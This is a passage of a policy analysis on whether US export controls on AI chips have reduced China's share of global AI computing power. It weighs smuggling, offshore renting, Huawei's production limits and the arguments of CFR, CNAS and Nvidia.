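|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 40% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| December 2021 | 38% | 37% | 9% | 16% |
| October 2022 | 30% | 51% | 8% | 10% |
| December 2023 | 14% | 66% | 6% | 13% |
| December 2024 | 23% | 62% | 3% | 11% |
| July 2025 | 18% | 69% | 4% | 10% |

The United States pulled ahead before the controls existed. Its recorded capacity more than doubled in April and May 2022 and was already 1.7 times China's by October, when BIS published its first general rule. In these figures, China's share did not consistently fall after new rules. It halved in 2023, when Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s for most of the year, and recovered in 2024, after BIS had restricted both chips. Delay may explain some of this, since a cluster often opens a year after its owner orders the chips.

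The European figures cast even more doubt on the claim that the controls reduced China's share. The EU's share halved between October 2022 and July 2025, even though European companies could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford. China's share fell by less, about two-fifths. If the EU's decline shows what happens to a region that invests more slowly than the United States, slower investment would be enough to explain all of China's decline.

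The comparison with Europe shows that a falling share is not by itself evidence that the controls worked. It doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because the dataset misses at least four-fifths of the world's capacity and its coverage is probably worst for China. Europe is also a poor stand-in for China because it has no equivalent of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. The market commentator Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capital spending of about $764 billion by the five American hyperscalers and $102 billion by China's four largest internet companies, a ratio of 7.5 to 1.

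McGuire argues that the spending gap is a result of the controls, because Chinese companies invest little when they can't get the chips that would make a data centre worth building. Their orders for 2 million H200s around the end of 2025 give this some support, since they would have cost about $54 billion, more than half of that $102 billion. But McGuire also cited a Goldman projection that Chinese spending would remain "largely stagnant". By some estimates it is instead growing by over 80% in 2026, slightly faster than American spending, so Chinese companies are evidently finding things to buy.

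### Beijing's own limits

China's government has also limited imports of American chips. It discouraged H20 purchases after Washington reopened sales in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 it let in only a fraction of the H200s that Washington had licensed. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites Reuters' sources as saying that regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

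These limits can't explain why China's share was falling before the middle of 2025, but they matter a good deal for 2026. Nvidia reportedly had a stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and the binding restriction on bringing them into mainland China at that point was Beijing's. If those chips crossed the border, they would increase the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies had officially acquired by the end of 2025 by more than half.

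Industrial policy now looks like a better explanation than bargaining for Beijing's refusal of the H20. McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips out of Washington, which was a sensible reading in December 2025. But if that were the reason, Beijing should have welcomed the H200, and it rationed the chip instead. Beijing might not have pursued industrial policy so hard if Washington had never shown that it could cut off supply, so some of the effect of Beijing's limits is due to the American ones.

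### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls on chips stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best products, while controls on chipmaking equipment stop Chinese factories from making equivalents. A government could keep either without the other, and the effects would differ, though people often treat the two as one policy.

If Washington dropped only the chip controls, Chinese companies could order H200s or B200s immediately, and China's share would rise as fast as Nvidia could deliver and Beijing would allow. If it dropped only the equipment controls, SMIC would need years to install new machines and learn to use them. The chip controls therefore probably explain most of the fall in China's share so far, to the extent that export controls explain it at all. The equipment and memory controls explain why Huawei hasn't filled the gap.

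Low yields are a serious problem for Chinese chip manufacturing. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield below 50%, against 90% at TSMC. According to Heffernan, CNAS estimated 26% for SMIC in September 2026. Huawei got dies from TSMC's better factories through Sophgo, and with open access it could presumably have ordered many more.

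Yet the equipment controls still allow large sales to China. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, Nikkei Asia reports. China also accounted for 29% of revenue at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML sells China older machines but not its most advanced ones. China can therefore expand its production of less advanced chips, and some of this equipment may also help SMIC make Ascends.

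A shortage of electricity is not a plausible explanation for China's limited share of AI computing power. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

### Where the chips went instead

Nvidia has generally been able to sell nearly every advanced chip it could get made, so an H100 that it couldn't sell to Alibaba went to another customer, usually an American one. The controls can therefore widen the gap between the two countries by increasing American computing power as well as limiting China's. The US policy on H200 exports follows the same reasoning in requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers a way to test such promises by converting chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers they use.

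A smaller but more visible part of the supply went to South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China fell, according to the National Law Review. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese customs data reported in SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). At $35,000 each, that would be about 184,000 chips.

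Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, either directly or through Microsoft and Oracle.

China's largest cloud companies were probably leasing just under 2 gigawatts across all foreign countries in 2026, so at least a third of Malaysia's 3 gigawatts must be for other customers or still unbuilt. The strongest candidate for "displaced" capacity is the 700,000 H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants.

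Nvidia's customers used Singapore mostly for billing, although American lawmakers suspected transshipment, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Singapore also matters as a base for companies, such as Megaspeed, that bought chips for data centres elsewhere.

If the November 2026 rule on remote access works, many of the chips in South-East Asia will be resold, most likely to American companies.

### What China might have had without the controls

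Measuring the effect of the controls means comparing China's actual share with the share it would have had without them. Nobody can observe that second share, but several figures suggest a range.

| Basis for the estimate | Implied Chinese share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2026 spending by the largest US and Chinese companies | 12% | The controls may have held Chinese spending down |
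| Official holdings plus the 2 million H200s on order | 16% | Buyers in a shortage often over-order, and the world total grew before Nvidia could have delivered |
| China's part of Nvidia's revenue before the controls | 20–25% | Includes gaming cards, and covers only Nvidia |
| Share of large clusters in October 2022 | 30% | Small sample, and the share was already falling |

All four figures are well above the 5.5% that Chinese companies officially own. A range of 12–20% seems reasonable, since the higher figures don't account for the American boom. On that basis, China's official share would have been two to four times as large without American controls and Beijing's response to them.

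The third premise, that Huawei, smuggling and offshore use don't make up the difference, holds when China is compared with the United States. Chinese companies could use perhaps 2.3 million to 2.8 million H100e from all sources at the end of 2025, while the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million. As Epoch notes, closing that gap would take millions of smuggled chips.

The effect of the controls is much less clear when measured against what China would have had without them. If China would have had 20% of the world's AI computing power, or 4 million H100e, its official holdings fell short by 2.9 million. Smuggling and renting made up 1.2 million to 1.7 million of that shortfall, or 40–60%. If its share would have been only 12%, they made up nearly all of the shortfall or more. This calculation overstates the effect of leakage, because Chinese companies would have rented some chips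 abroad even without the controls. Still, the controls could have had a large effect on how much computing power China owns and quite a small effect on how much it can use.

Even then, the controls would have raised costs, through the markup on smuggled chips and the risk of losing rented ones.

### The Council on Foreign Relations: the gap is wide and the controls preserve it

McGuire sees Huawei's weakness in chip production as evidence that the controls work. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the two companies' published plans imply a ratio of seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei can't make up the difference in quantity, because even a hundredfold increase in its output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. McGuire argues that selling H200s to China would give up this advantage. Exports of 3 million in 2026 would provide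 China with more computing power that year than it could produce annually until 2028 or 2029.

Later estimates mostly support the part about Huawei. Epoch thinks Huawei's output of computing power could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

But Huawei's output is only part of the computing power China uses, so a wide gap in production is compatible with rather leaky controls. McGuire's comparison leaves out smuggled chips and mentions renting mainly to note that the rules allowed it. Smuggled and rented chips together probably gave Chinese companies more computing power by the end of 2025 than all the Ascends made in the previous two years.

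The gap in computing power also overstates the gap in models. Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, according to 80,000 Hours. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training should by itself be worth about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of this through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation. Defenders of the controls can fairly answer that six months is still a lead, and that serving a distilled model to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips.

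McGuire's warning about the H200 remains untested, since Nvidia seems to have delivered only about 100,000 of them.

### CNAS: smuggling significantly undermines the controls

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 1–40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (median 10%) and 1–30% of the inference capacity (median 6%). They had reason to expect a large trade, because China has a long history of smuggling American technology and its developers badly wanted Nvidia's chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips for training.

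Their case has become stronger since they made it in June 2025. By Epoch's median estimates, smuggling supplied nearly a third of the computing power that Chinese customers acquired inside China in 2024 (159,000 H100e, compared with 340,000 from Huawei and official Nvidia sales). In 2025 it supplied about 45%, almost as much as Huawei and official Nvidia sales combined. A rule that stops official sales while this much is smuggled in is not working as its designers intended.

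The enforcement budget makes this less surprising. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Whether this "significantly undermines" the controls depends on their purpose. A few thousand smuggled B200s would defeat controls meant to deny advanced chips to the Chinese military. The leakage matters less if the purpose was to keep China's total computing power far below America's, because even the high estimate leaves China with 13.5% of the world's supply. The quantities are very uncertain, and the low estimate would add only 1.5 percentage points to China's share.

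In their CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist say the export controls should stay but need much better enforcement. Besides location checks on chips, they want rewards for whistleblowers and a 64% larger budget for BIS. McGuire also wants to keep the controls, so he and they disagree less than their headlines suggest.

### Nvidia and the H200's defenders: exclusion strengthens Chinese rivals

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue that withholding them helps Huawei in the long run. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. Chinese developers also learn to write for Huawei's software, CANN, instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Eventually, they argue, Huawei can sell abroad, and the United States will have lost both the revenue and the leverage. McGuire acknowledges that worries about Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration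 to allow H200 sales.

Nvidia once had about 90% of China's AI chip market, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50% in May 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. A year later Huang said that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the market. Huawei's AI chip revenue is growing quickly, and DeepSeek has adapted a leading model to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huang has also claimed that China is "right behind us", and the trend up to mid-2025 gives that claim some support. The best Chinese chip was about ten times slower than the best Western one in 2018 and three times slower in mid-2025.

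The argument is weakest in assuming that more revenue would lead Huawei to produce more chips. More demand won't increase output while yields and memory are the bottleneck, and Nvidia's return wouldn't take many sales from Huawei, which can't fill the orders it has. The hardware gap between the two companies has also started to widen again. According to Heffernan, Epoch rates Nvidia's B300 at roughly seven times the arithmetic performance of Huawei's 950 series.

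It is also unclear whether selling chips to China would have kept it dependent on Nvidia, because the Chinese government is determined to replace Nvidia. Beijing listed AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 development plan, five years before the chip controls, and kept steering companies towards domestic chips after Washington approved H200 sales.

The argument is stronger for software. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, which shows how much developers relied on Nvidia's CUDA. Every company that now has to make Huawei's CANN work reduces that reliance, and the improvements to CANN will remain if SMIC ever solves its manufacturing problems. Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA would be a real benefit of limited sales, but it has to be weighed against the training capacity that an H200 provides immediately.

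Nvidia profits from the policy it recommends, and Congress is investigating Huang over the suspected diversion of its chips, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The company's claims about Huawei are therefore worth checking against figures from other sources, which so far show that Huawei has plenty of customers but too few chips to supply them.
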